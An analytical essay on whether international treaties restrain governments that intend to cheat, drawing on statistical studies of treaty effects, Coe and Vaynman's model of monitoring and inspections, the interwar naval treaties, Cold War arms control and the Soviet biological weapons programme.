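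Simmons and Hopkins replied that a treaty can screen out governments that do not intend to comply and still constrain those that sign. Even if only governments that intend to comply sign, they later face temptations they did not foresee, and they will try harder to resist because they have staked their reputation. They added that the improvement before signature might also be an effect of the treaty, since a government that plans to sign has a reason to get its policies in order first. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because good behaviour then counts as evidence that the treaty works whether it comes before or after signing.

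Their statistical objections were more damaging. One variable in von Stein's model identified signatories almost perfectly, so the model had no valid solution, and it put the probability of signing above 99.9999 per cent for 1,232 observations. Simmons and Hopkins also changed her assumptions one at a time. For a country one year past its last restriction, the estimated effect was 12.9 points with the correction for hidden causes and 16.4 points without it. Most of the drop from 27 points therefore came from other choices, mainly how each model handled the passage of time.

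Simmons and Hopkins then used matching, comparing each signatory with a non-signatory that looked the same beforehand. From 66 countries that signed and 1,634 six-year stretches in which a country did not, they found good matches for 42 to 47 of the signatories. The matched countries had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and were similar in wealth, membership of the main trade agreement and openness to foreign capital, which they took as signs of a government's will to liberalise. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their matches to impose restrictions.

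The margin of error on that figure runs from about 4 to 43 points, and as Simmons and Hopkins admit, matching can't remove differences that nobody measured. They also had to leave out around a third of the signatories for lack of a comparable country. But even in the lowest estimates they discuss, the treaty cut the chance that a country would return to restrictions from 24 to 11 per cent. The evidence suggests that Article VIII did constrain countries, though the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of model.

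This evidence concerns monetary rules rather than weapons. Currency restrictions are hard to hide from the importers and banks they affect, and a government that wants foreign investment gains from a reputation for keeping its word. A state that wrongly trusts its neighbour to follow exchange rules does not risk invasion as a result. Kreps and Arend report that some realists expect less adherence to security agreements for roughly this reason, since another state's cheating could do immediate and grave harm.

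### The closest test on weapons

Separating an arms-control treaty's effect from what its members already intended is hard, because a government acting in bad faith works hardest to conceal its intentions. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), which examined the Non-Proliferation Treaty between 1970 and 2000. Earlier work had been inconclusive. They counted thirteen statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Their count appears in *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a review from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

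Fuhrmann and Lupu also used matching. They compared treaty members in a given year with non-members that closely resembled them, including in their estimated likelihood of ratifying the treaty. A country that was very likely to ratify presumably had little interest in the bomb, so this estimate is a rough measure of what its government wanted beforehand. If two countries seemed equally likely to ratify and only one did, a later difference between them is better evidence of the treaty's effect than a comparison of all members with all non-members.

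They estimated that non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for members. They found that members were also less likely to acquire the weapons.

The main objection is that two governments can have similar observable characteristics but want different things. CSIS points out that states which want the bomb have good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that an unmeasured influence would have to be quite powerful to reverse their result. That is reassuring about most possible influences, but less so about a secret desire for nuclear weapons, which would very strongly affect whether a state pursues them.

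Poor data also make it hard to measure the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Researchers often can't be sure which states had a weapons programme or when it started and stopped, and there are so few cases that reclassifying a handful can change the result. They probably also miss more programmes among members, which have more reason to hide them than states that never promised to abstain. By 2000 nearly every country had joined. The few that had not included India, Israel and Pakistan, which were all nuclear-armed and are hard to compare with any member.

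CSIS still called the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but warned that statistical methods may be unable to settle the question because researchers cannot assign countries to a treaty at random. The treaty probably did reduce the pursuit of nuclear weapons, but a sixfold difference probably overstates its effect, since hidden intentions and hidden programmes would both make the treaty look more effective than it was.

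Kaplow argues in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* that each state keeps its arms-control promises only while it expects enough others to keep theirs, so news of violations should lead to more violations. His data on violations of the nuclear non-proliferation rules strongly supported this. If membership merely recorded fixed intentions, other members' behaviour shouldn't have affected compliance. However, a more dangerous world might make several governments want the bomb at once, which could produce much the same pattern.

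### Why a government would join a treaty it expects to break

Simmons and Hopkins think that, as a rule, only a government that intends to comply will accept the burdens of joining a treaty. The best-known counterexample is the United Nations Convention against Torture. In *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (2011), James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff argued that some dictators join it as a threat. A dictator who signs and goes on torturing people is more likely to be prosecuted if he falls from power. His opponents can see that this gives him even more reason to hold on by any means, and some of them give up. The theory predicts that dictators who torture heavily are more likely to sign than those who torture less. It also predicts that regimes that sign will face less opposition and last longer, and Hollyer and Rosendorff found evidence for this.

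Little of this mechanism carries over to weapons, because it works only if the dictator's opponents know about the torture, whereas a government with a forbidden weapons plant usually wants nobody to know about it. Other states also have more at stake. As Kaplow notes, one government's mistreatment of its own citizens does not directly make another more likely to do the same, but a state's new weapon might make its neighbours more likely to build their own. Neighbours therefore have much stronger reasons to watch for secret weapons than for human rights abuses, and signing an arms treaty in bad faith is riskier than doing so with a human rights treaty.

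Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, studied the 109 states eligible to join treaties that ban nuclear weapons from a region. States involved in military conflicts, or with the resources for a nuclear programme, were less likely to ratify, the opposite of what happened with torture. Many of the governments most likely to want nuclear weapons therefore stay out when joining is voluntary. States that expected conflict with a nuclear power were more likely to ratify, perhaps because these treaties ask the nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons against members.

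Some governments that are tempted to violate an agreement join it anyway. Kreps and Arend observe that realists would expect states to sign some agreements for appearances and ignore them when they become inconvenient. CSIS describes a country that plans to build nuclear weapons but joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty because its allies insist, because it wants civilian nuclear technology, or because staying out would make it a pariah. It then faces inspectors and the threat of sanctions, so the treaty may constrain it despite its plans. A third type of country joins sincerely but later changes leaders, and withdrawing would then reveal the new leaders' intentions.

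Membership may even protect a violator. *Enforcement* (2022), a chapter of the book *Signing Away the Bomb*, finds that violators that belong to more non-proliferation agreements are less likely to face costly punishment. Its explanation is that other governments judge a violator's real preferences partly by which agreements it has joined. If so, a government could deliberately gain some leniency by joining more of them. But countries with many memberships may also be punished less because their violations are milder or because they are easier to persuade.

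### Averages and determined cheats

Suppose 100 states join a ban on a weapon that only ten of them ever wanted. The treaty leads eight of the ten to give up their programmes and has no effect on the other two. A statistical study would correctly find that the treaty had cut the number of weapons programmes by 80 per cent, but a country next door to one of the remaining two would be no safer from that neighbour.

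Studying only the states that cheat leads to the opposite mistake, underestimating the effect of agreements. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* argues that since the late 1970s, when American legislation made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have failed to stop nuclear programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting. Leaders who were vulnerable to sanctions anticipated them and never began, so the programmes that went ahead belonged mostly to leaders whom sanctions were least likely to move. Someone who studied only those programmes would conclude that sanctions never work.

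Averages can also understate a treaty's effect on a state determined to cheat. Fuhrmann and Lupu measure whether a state pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, which doesn't capture cases where a treaty only made a programme smaller. A treaty that delays a programme can even appear to have failed. If a researcher counts every year of work as a year of pursuit, a project stretched from five years to twenty counts as four times as many years of violation.

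According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. Several members tried, and historians have to examine each programme separately to find out whether inspectors, sanctions, air raids or the country's own engineers held it back.

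## The case that monitoring and penalties can restrain a state that would rather cheat

A treaty could restrain a government that would rather cheat if its leaders expect the other side to catch them early and leave them worse off than if they had complied. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) develops this argument in a formal model. Coe and Vaynman argue that with good enough monitoring, neither side has to trust the other, and hostile aims make no difference. Downs and colleagues had already shown that punishment can sustain a treaty among governments that would all cheat if they stood to gain, provided the cheating is detected. Coe and Vaynman work out how likely detection has to be, and why governments so often refuse the inspections that would make it likely.

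### A bargain between a watcher and a rival

In the model, two states disagree about something, such as territory. One, the rival, might secretly build a new weapon, which the other, the watcher, wants to prevent. In each round the watcher either makes an offer about the dispute or takes costly action, which could mean war, air strikes, sanctions or building weapons of its own. If the rival accepts the offer, it then secretly decides whether to spend money on the weapon. The attempt may succeed in that round. If it fails, the watcher may detect it before the next round. A successful attempt becomes known at once, because a government with a new weapon gains bargaining power by revealing it.

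Without a deal, the rival tries to arm whenever it can. The watcher either puts up with this or acts against it, and either way the two sides waste resources that an agreement could have saved. Under a deal, the rival gives up the weapon and the watcher offers it better terms in the dispute. If the watcher catches the rival cheating, it withdraws those terms and both states act as they would have without a deal.

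A deal without inspectors, in which the watcher relies on its own spies and satellites, is possible if and only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right-hand side is the rival's temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs k, and λ (lambda) is the chance that it succeeds in a given round. W is the rival's expected payoff from then on if it gets the weapon, and V is its expected payoff if the watcher catches and punishes it. W − V is therefore how much better off the rival is armed than caught. Because governments value the future somewhat less than the present, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth δ (delta) now, where δ is less than 1.

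The left-hand side is what the rival risks by cheating. S is the surplus from peace, the total the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war. The watcher can offer the rival up to all of S as a reward for complying. If it had to offer more, the watcher would do better without the deal. The rival loses the reward if its attempt succeeds, because the weapon becomes known, or if the attempt fails and the watcher detects it. τ (tau) is the chance that the watcher detects a failed attempt.

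The larger the prize, the higher the chance of detection must be for the deal to hold. Suppose δ is 0.9, the surplus from peace is 1.5, and each attempt costs 0.1 and has a one-in-five chance of success. If the prize is 4, the temptation is 0.62, and the deal holds once the chance of detection reaches about 0.32. If the prize is 8, the temptation is 1.34, and the chance of detection must reach about 0.99. If the prize is 9, the deal fails even with certain detection, because the rival might finish the weapon before the watcher can react.

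More frequent checks can save that last deal. If the watcher checks twice as often, each round is half as long. An attempt then lowers the state's payoff by 0.05 per round and has a one-in-ten chance of success, and δ rises to about 0.95. Even with a prize of 9, the deal then requires only about a 0.52 chance of detection in each round.

How much a state gains by cheating depends partly on what the treaty requires. Coe and Vaynman point out that limiting a technically advanced state to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to zero, because a few hidden warheads matter much less when every state already has a hundred.

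They also reach a conclusion they call remarkably counterintuitive: two states could make a deal however much one of them wanted to cheat, if inspectors could see everything relevant to the treaty and reveal nothing else. The other state would learn of any cheating immediately and respond as it would have without a treaty, so it would be no worse off for having signed. While the rival complied, both sides would save money. This is a good answer to Dodge's worry that treaties disarm the honest side, but only if signing a treaty doesn't make that side slower to respond, and Dodge thinks it does.

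### Why governments refuse inspectors

Rivals sign fewer arms-control agreements than we would expect if perfect monitoring could support almost any deal. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts only about 225 since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security, in which inspections strong enough to expose cheating may also weaken the inspected state by revealing its secrets. For example, an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman think this is why Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had given up its weapons programmes.

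A deal with inspectors therefore has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is the same inequality as before, with τ now standing for the better chance of detection that inspectors provide. (S and V also change if the inspectors' discoveries would make the watcher prefer to punish cheating by force.) The security requirement is that the inspectors must not learn so much that the watcher would rather attack than keep the deal. If X is what the watcher can expect from a conflict once inspectors have been inside the rival's territory, the condition is:

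1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The disputed good is worth 1 per round, or 1/(1 − δ) over all rounds. The left-hand side adds the 1 from the current round, which the two states have already divided, to what each could get by openly breaking the deal. The watcher could use what the inspectors learned and start a conflict, which is worth δX. The rival could expel the inspectors and rush to arm, which is worth −k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V]. If the left-hand side exceeds 1/(1 − δ), no division can satisfy both states.

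In the earlier example, the dispute is worth 10. Suppose that without inspections the watcher would expect 7.5 from a conflict and the rival 1, which leaves the surplus of 1.5. With a prize of 4, the deal survives as long as inspections raise what the watcher expects from a conflict to no more than about 8.31. With a prize of 8, the limit is about 7.51, and inspectors would have to catch nearly every attempt while learning almost nothing else of military value.

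How hard it is to verify a ban depends on the weapon and the state. Inspectors can check a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium by visiting a few large plants, but checking a ban on turning them into warheads could mean searching many military bases, because that work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise as testing ordinary explosives. Inspections also threaten a secretive government more than an open one. Inspectors have less to discover in a country where civilian firms own the relevant sites and newspapers already report on most public affairs.

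### What rivals agreed to limit

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq, on talks between the world wars and on the Cold War. They estimate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over the past two centuries. The table below covers the talks between great powers.

| Talks | Could rivals check without inspectors? | What inspectors might have exposed | Result |
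| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battleships, 1921–22 | Yes, through spies and the press | Not an issue | Limits without inspectors |
| Armies and air forces, 1920s and 1930s | No | British shortages of war material | No agreement |
| Freeze on missiles and bombers, 1964 | No | Warhead designs and targets | No agreement |
| SALT I, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Not an issue | Limits without inspectors |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No | Secrets at almost any arms plant | No agreement |
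| INF Treaty, 1987 | No | Much less, under narrower inspections | Ban with inspectors |

In 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the leading naval powers stop building battleships for ten years and keep the American, British and Japanese fleets at a ratio of 10:10:6. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, the American and Japanese navies each considered the other its likeliest enemy. Their governments still signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, although it did not provide for inspectors. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long from one source or another.

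Armies and air forces were much harder to watch. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and factories that built airliners could switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections because it wanted to be sure that Germany remained weaker. Britain refused them. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some British stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had also promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France, and ministers feared that the French would see how little help it could give.

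Coe and Vaynman cite the Allied inspections in Germany after Versailles as evidence that inspectors could verify limits on armies, while Dodge cites them as evidence that arms control fails, since Germany cheated anyway. Both could be right if the inspectors saw the violations and the Allies then did too little about them.

Under the naval limits, the United States gave up 771,000 tons of battleships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012). The limits had less effect than those figures suggest, because the three countries shifted their competition to heavy cruisers and submarines. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference*, argues that in the treaty the governments only agreed to what they already wanted. Britain, for example, had been planning its military budgets since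 1919 on the assumption that it would fight no major war for ten years.

Costlow's reading fits 1922 better than the 1930s, when Japan wanted a larger fleet. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) concludes that Japanese leaders thought, probably correctly, that the limits might get in the way of building an empire. A government has little reason to leave a treaty that doesn't restrict it, so the limits probably did constrain Japan by then.

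The same study describes a limit that did little to constrain a hostile government. In 1935 Hitler agreed to keep the German navy to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's, hoping to end Germany's isolation and divide Britain from France. Germany had so few ships that it would have needed many years to reach that limit. Even perfect monitoring would not have changed what Germany built in those years.

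Coe and Vaynman concede that spies could miss small breaches of the tonnage limits, but they accept the Admiralty's view that it would easily detect large ones. The battleship *Bismarck* is hard to reconcile with this view. It was 19 per cent over the limit, yet the Admiralty fully accepted its true size only after it had sunk. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Bismarck (1939); Warship; Battleship*, the extra size left it better protected than most foreign ships. Japan's Mogami-class cruisers were probably the worst offenders against the tonnage limit, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog.

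Bigger excesses in tonnage were probably harder to hide. In a Nuremberg transcript on the Battleship Bismarck Website, Germany's former naval chief, Erich Raeder, agreed that any foreign expert who saw a supposedly 10,000-ton ship at sea would notice that it was really 26,000 tons. Still, spies seem to have counted battleships more reliably than they estimated their tonnage.

### Satellites, scanners and Soviet shame

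American and Soviet officials understood the trade-off early in the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report observed that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. Soviet diplomats raised the same problem at the United Nations in 1959. That year the Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica, where they did not threaten its other military secrets. It kept refusing most inspections at home, and the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground explosions because the two sides could not agree on how to inspect for them.

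In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspectors to verify compliance. The Soviet Union refused. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman show that American officials did not much want Soviet inspectors either. Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and look bad.

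Satellites made a similar deal possible eight years later. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) restricted missile silos and submarines instead of missiles because American satellites could reliably observe launchers but not missiles. Better satellites may not fully explain why a deal became possible, though. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that a freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States.

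The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were small and mobile, so satellites could not keep track of them. American negotiators at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". As an agreement came closer, officials in Washington realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States. They nicknamed the plan "Fruit Loops", because it would have let the Soviets inspect even the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended dropping all on-site inspections.

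Engineers solved part of the monitoring problem at a Soviet factory that made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. The missiles had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes. American laboratories developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage without anyone opening the canister, so inspectors could tell which missile was leaving while learning little else about it.

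Soviet leaders were also changing their minds about what they had to hide. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 on inspections of conventional forces in Europe, Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame". The political members outvoted him, having concluded that inspections would embarrass the army more than they would endanger the country.

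The scanner is stronger evidence for the theory than the Politburo's change of mind, because an engineer can judge how much a scanner reveals without knowing whether the two countries signed a treaty. It is harder to tell whether Soviet leaders accepted inspections because the risk looked smaller or decided the risk was small because they already wanted a deal.

All of this evidence is mainly about when governments make agreements, and much less about whether monitoring restrained them afterwards. In the model, neither state cheats once a deal is in place, because each knows everything in the formula except whether its rival is secretly arming, and the deal makes complying the better choice. A real-world violation must mean that someone misjudged the chance of detection, the penalty or the gain from cheating.

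Vaynman's later book also qualifies the claim that hostile aims don't matter. She argues that states sign nothing with a rival they firmly expect to cheat, because intrusive monitoring is burdensome. They become willing to risk an agreement with strong monitoring when political upheaval makes them less sure what the rival wants. The INF Treaty fits this pattern. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. The Soviets had been wondering how the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses in the 1986 elections would affect Reagan.

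Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, likewise say that states don't need to trust each other to comply, but each must think the other sees some benefit in a deal. A government that plans to cheat could exploit this, and can benefit from the same doubts as one that is truly changing course.

### If the penalty does not follow

The model includes only penalties that the monitoring state would want to carry out. If that state would rather tolerate a newly armed rival than fight or join an arms race, the rival knows this and discounts any threat to do more. But the model treats the monitoring state as a single calculating actor. Real governments have to consider voters, allies and budgets, so they may not impose a penalty even when it would serve the country's interests.

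The formula can include this by multiplying the chance of detection by the chance that the watcher then responds. In the earlier example with a prize of 4, the deal needed a detection chance of about 0.32. If the rival expects a response only half the time, that chance has to reach about 0.65. If it expects a response one time in four, no amount of monitoring is enough. With a prize of 8, both detection and a response have to be almost certain.

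The naval treaties failed partly for this reason. The obvious penalty for Japan's leaving them was a new building race, which the richer United States could expect to win. But the American fleet was below even its treaty limits, and public opinion made rearmament difficult. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, American negotiators in 1935 and 1936 therefore had no way to make Japan reconsider. Arms Control Wonk notes that even in 1936, the United States did not plan to reach its permitted strength until 1942.

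Critics of arms control say the treaties lulled the United States. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation at the 1930 London naval conference, disagreed. He blamed Congress and the president, backed by the public, for not building the ships the treaty allowed. As a former negotiator, he had an interest in defending the treaty, but the American fleet was in fact below its limits, which supports his view. Even if he was right, the United States had given Japan little reason to fear the consequences of leaving the treaty.

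Egel and Vaynman give another reason states hesitate to punish violations: the usual penalty is to leave the treaty or break it in return, which also ends any benefits the treaty still provides. Washington negotiated the INF Treaty while the Soviet violation at Krasnoyarsk was still unresolved. The new treaty may have justified that decision, but a government that can predict such decisions will expect small violations to go unpunished. Egel and Vaynman recommend treaties with penalties that fall short of ending the agreement. In the model, a milder penalty leaves the violator with less to lose, but it may still deter more cheating if other states are much more likely to impose it.

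### If the evidence is unclear

The model also assumes that a state may miss its rival's cheating but never suspects a rival that is complying. Coe and Vaynman say that occasional false alarms would not change their main results, although the more frequent they are, the harder a deal is to sustain. If a complying state faces a 10 per cent chance of wrongful punishment every round, the deal will last only about ten rounds on average. Complying is then worth less, so it is less likely to outweigh the gain from cheating.

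If the watcher waits for conclusive proof, it can avoid punishing innocent states, but it will also let some guilty ones go, which weakens deterrence just as poorer detection would. A government that wants to cheat can exploit this by choosing violations with an innocent explanation, such as a missile test that might have been of a permitted type or a factory that might be civilian.

Better monitoring doesn't necessarily make the evidence clearer. During the Cold War, American officials wanted verification systems that would give unambiguous answers about Soviet compliance. O'Neill, in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, uses a simple model to show that one system can be better than another at deterring violations and avoiding false alarms, yet give more ambiguous evidence. If the rate of cheating stayed the same, an alarm from the more reliable system would be more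 believable. But a more reliable system also discourages cheating, so a larger share of its alarms may concern innocent states.

Suppose that half of all rivals cheat under a weak monitoring system, which catches half of the cheats and wrongly accuses 10 per cent of the honest states. About 83 per cent of its accusations are correct. A better system catches 90 per cent of cheats, wrongly accuses only 5 per cent of honest states, and deters so well that only 5 per cent of rivals cheat. Slightly less than half of its accusations are correct. If the monitoring state decides not to act on such doubtful evidence, it removes the threat that was keeping most of its rivals honest.

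## Biological weapons: the Soviet programme under a treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention had no monitoring system. The Soviet Union helped write it and signed it in 1972, and for roughly the next two decades ran a biological weapons programme that the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls by far the largest and most sophisticated of any nation.

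Historians know much less about this programme than about Soviet missiles. The documents from the years when Soviet leaders decided on it are still secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that none of the officers who ran it has spoken about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Most of the evidence comes from scientists on the civilian side, whose clearances were too low for them to learn why their superiors had ordered the work. Raymond Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg interviewed about a dozen of these scientists for their 2012 history. Each has also written about the programme separately, but agreement between them adds little independent confirmation.

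### How the convention lost its inspections

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme, though no treaty required him to. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its stocks, with American and foreign reporters watching, and began converting the laboratories to other work.

Britain, which had also given up its biological weapons, wanted a separate treaty banning them. Until then, negotiators had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty until 1971, when it changed its position. The Soviet Union and the United States then settled the final text between them. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), they removed two key provisions, on-site verification and a ban on research, from the British draft.

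Deleting the research ban and on-site verification helped a government that meant to cheat. A laboratory could lawfully study plague bacteria until its work turned into the development of a weapon, and outsiders, unable to inspect the laboratory, would have had to guess when that happened. But the United States agreed to both deletions, so Soviet bad faith can't fully explain the treaty's weakness.

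### The expansion

Leitenberg writes that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the very end of 1971, about four months before the convention opened for signature. Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971. Either way, Soviet leaders decided to expand their biological weapons programme before they signed the convention banning such programmes, which is unusually clear evidence that they did not intend to comply when they joined.

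The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons programme, which went back to about 1928, but according to Zilinskas it had stagnated by the end of the 1960s. The new version would use genetic engineering, which Western scientists were only then inventing, to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons.

The ministries of defence, agriculture and health took part in the programme, together with a new organisation, Biopreparat. Biopreparat looked like a civilian enterprise but secretly reported to the military directorate in charge of biological weapons. Its cover was believable because the Soviet Union had a large and genuine industry that used microbes to make medicines and food supplements. Leitenberg puts the whole programme at 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the facilities were standby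 plants that together could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for war.

The programme's staff are harder to count than its sites, and any estimate depends on whom it includes. Counting everyone employed at the 40 to 50 facilities would include people who did ordinary medical or agricultural work, while counting only those who knew they were working on weapons would leave out people whose research was used in weapons without their knowledge. Former employees can't easily settle the number, because the authorities kept the parts of the programme strictly separate and few people saw more than their own part.

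### Who wanted it

Two men were most responsible for the expansion, and only one of them seems to have cared much about weapons. The other, Yuri Ovchinnikov, was a gifted biochemist and, in the early 1970s, one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. He wanted the expansion's funding to help Soviet biology catch up. Until 1964 Stalin and then Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology.

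Vladimir Pasechnik, who later defected from the programme, said that Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, arguing that national defence required biological weapons based on the new techniques. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum but knew of it from friends in the Academy of Sciences. Ovchinnikov is also said to have remarked that scientists would get nothing for offering the Central Committee ten drugs but full support for offering one weapon, though Zilinskas is not sure he said it. Several scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons research and saw it as a way to gain influence and funds.

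Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor, had run the army's biological weapons work since 1954. In the late 1960s some of his colleagues thought that the work was achieving little and that a country with so many nuclear weapons did not need it. Ovchinnikov gave Smirnov the counterargument that the Americans might be about to use genetic engineering to make new weapons. Brezhnev's Politburo left most military decisions to the General Staff, where very few people knew that the biological programme existed. A handful of people, some of whom had careers and budgets at stake, therefore probably decided to break the convention.

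All the former Soviet weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings at which officers said that the United States was cheating by continuing its work on biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit had been superficial. Before 1969 the American programme had placed 288 contracts with universities and other educational institutions and 440 with industrial firms, so Soviet officers could plausibly imagine that the work had moved there. But Zilinskas thinks that the most senior intelligence officials saw the raw reports and knew that the United States had stopped.

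From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon announced the end of the American offensive biological weapons programme, they used a double agent to claim that a secret offensive programme was still running. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

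It is hard to say how much harm this operation did. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call it a "horrendous mistake" in their joint book, and the Federation of American Scientists' review of the book says the operation may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. Leitenberg later concluded that it had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He had interviewed former officials and scientists, Soviet intelligence had never located the supposed American programme, and the messages do not appear in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992. But papers written fifteen years after a decision are weak evidence about what caused it, and the false messages arrived during the months when Smirnov and Ovchinnikov were making their case. The messages may have made it easier to win over doubters, but even without them, Ovchinnikov would have wanted the money and Smirnov would have wanted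 to save his directorate.

If Soviet leaders expanded their programme because they sincerely thought the Americans were cheating, inspections in both countries might have removed their reason for it. But if insiders used the American threat mainly as an argument for funding, inspections would have needed to detect the violations.

Zilinskas also quotes, second-hand, a remark that Brezhnev supposedly made to the Politburo in 1971. Communists, it says, must go along with the capitalists for a while to get their credits and technology, but will keep building up their forces and return to a more aggressive policy by the mid-1980s. The remark appears without a source as the epigraph to *The Farewell Dossier*, an article about Soviet theft of Western technology by Gus Weiss, an American national security official who did not witness the meeting. If authentic, it would be striking evidence of bad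 faith at the top.

The remark is also hard to reconcile with other evidence. Savranskaya (2013), in *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary, 1973*, summarises a Soviet insider's diary as showing that Brezhnev put détente above class struggle, to the dismay of his Politburo colleagues. The two accounts could both be true, since Brezhnev might well have promised an aggressive policy later to calm those colleagues. Without an original source, though, the remark is weak evidence. The decision to expand the programme is much better evidence of what Soviet leaders intended.

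### Exposure

American intelligence on the programme was poor throughout the 1970s and only a little better in the 1980s. According to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the United States reported a Soviet violation to Congress in January 1984. But it could not describe the work inside the institutes until 1989, when Pasechnik, who directed one of them, defected to Britain. Leitenberg dates the defection to late October and Zilinskas to March. So the other parties got a clear view of Soviet conduct by luck, about seventeen years after the Soviet Union signed the convention it had helped write.

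In March 1990 the American and British governments jointly asked Moscow to shut the programme down. Between May 1990 and July 1991 President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher and their ministers and ambassadors raised it up to fifteen more times. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly told them that the programme did not exist, though Politburo papers show he knew it did. The papers also show that by November 1986 Soviet leaders were discussing a plan to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the programme, but the destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989.

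Gorbachev had accepted deep cuts in missiles over his generals' objections, so his refusal on biological weapons needs explaining. Leitenberg points out that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev, who in these months was dealing with the reunification of Germany, food shortages in Moscow, republics demanding independence, and hardliners whose support he had begun to seek. He may have been unable to close the programme. That alone would not explain why he denied it existed, but admitting it would have obliged him to try to close it.

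Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first post-Soviet president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. He promised to end it and to dismiss the men who had run it, but they kept their jobs, and more scientists defected and reported that work was continuing. In September 1992 the United States and Britain got Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, which committed it to open its military biological facilities to visits. Russian negotiators then spent years arguing over how the visits would work, and the talks ended in 1996. President Clinton appealed to Yeltsin several times, but by Leitenberg's account Yeltsin had long since lost interest.

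Foreigners gained much more access to the civilian institutes. American and European programmes paid to convert Biopreparat's institutes and those of the agriculture ministry to peaceful work, which also let outsiders see what the scientists there were doing. Three main laboratories of the defence ministry stayed closed to outsiders. Money probably explains the difference more than law does, since the civilian institutes needed foreign funding to survive, while the army's could count on the state.

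After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia took back Yeltsin's admission. It now officially maintains that the Soviet Union did only defensive research, and it has made disclosing information about the old programme a crime. In 2012 Putin wrote about future weapons based on new principles, including "genetic" ones, and his defence minister promised to carry out the tasks Putin had set. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found this alarming. In 2014 Leitenberg still thought that outsiders could not know whether the closed laboratories were continuing an offensive programme.

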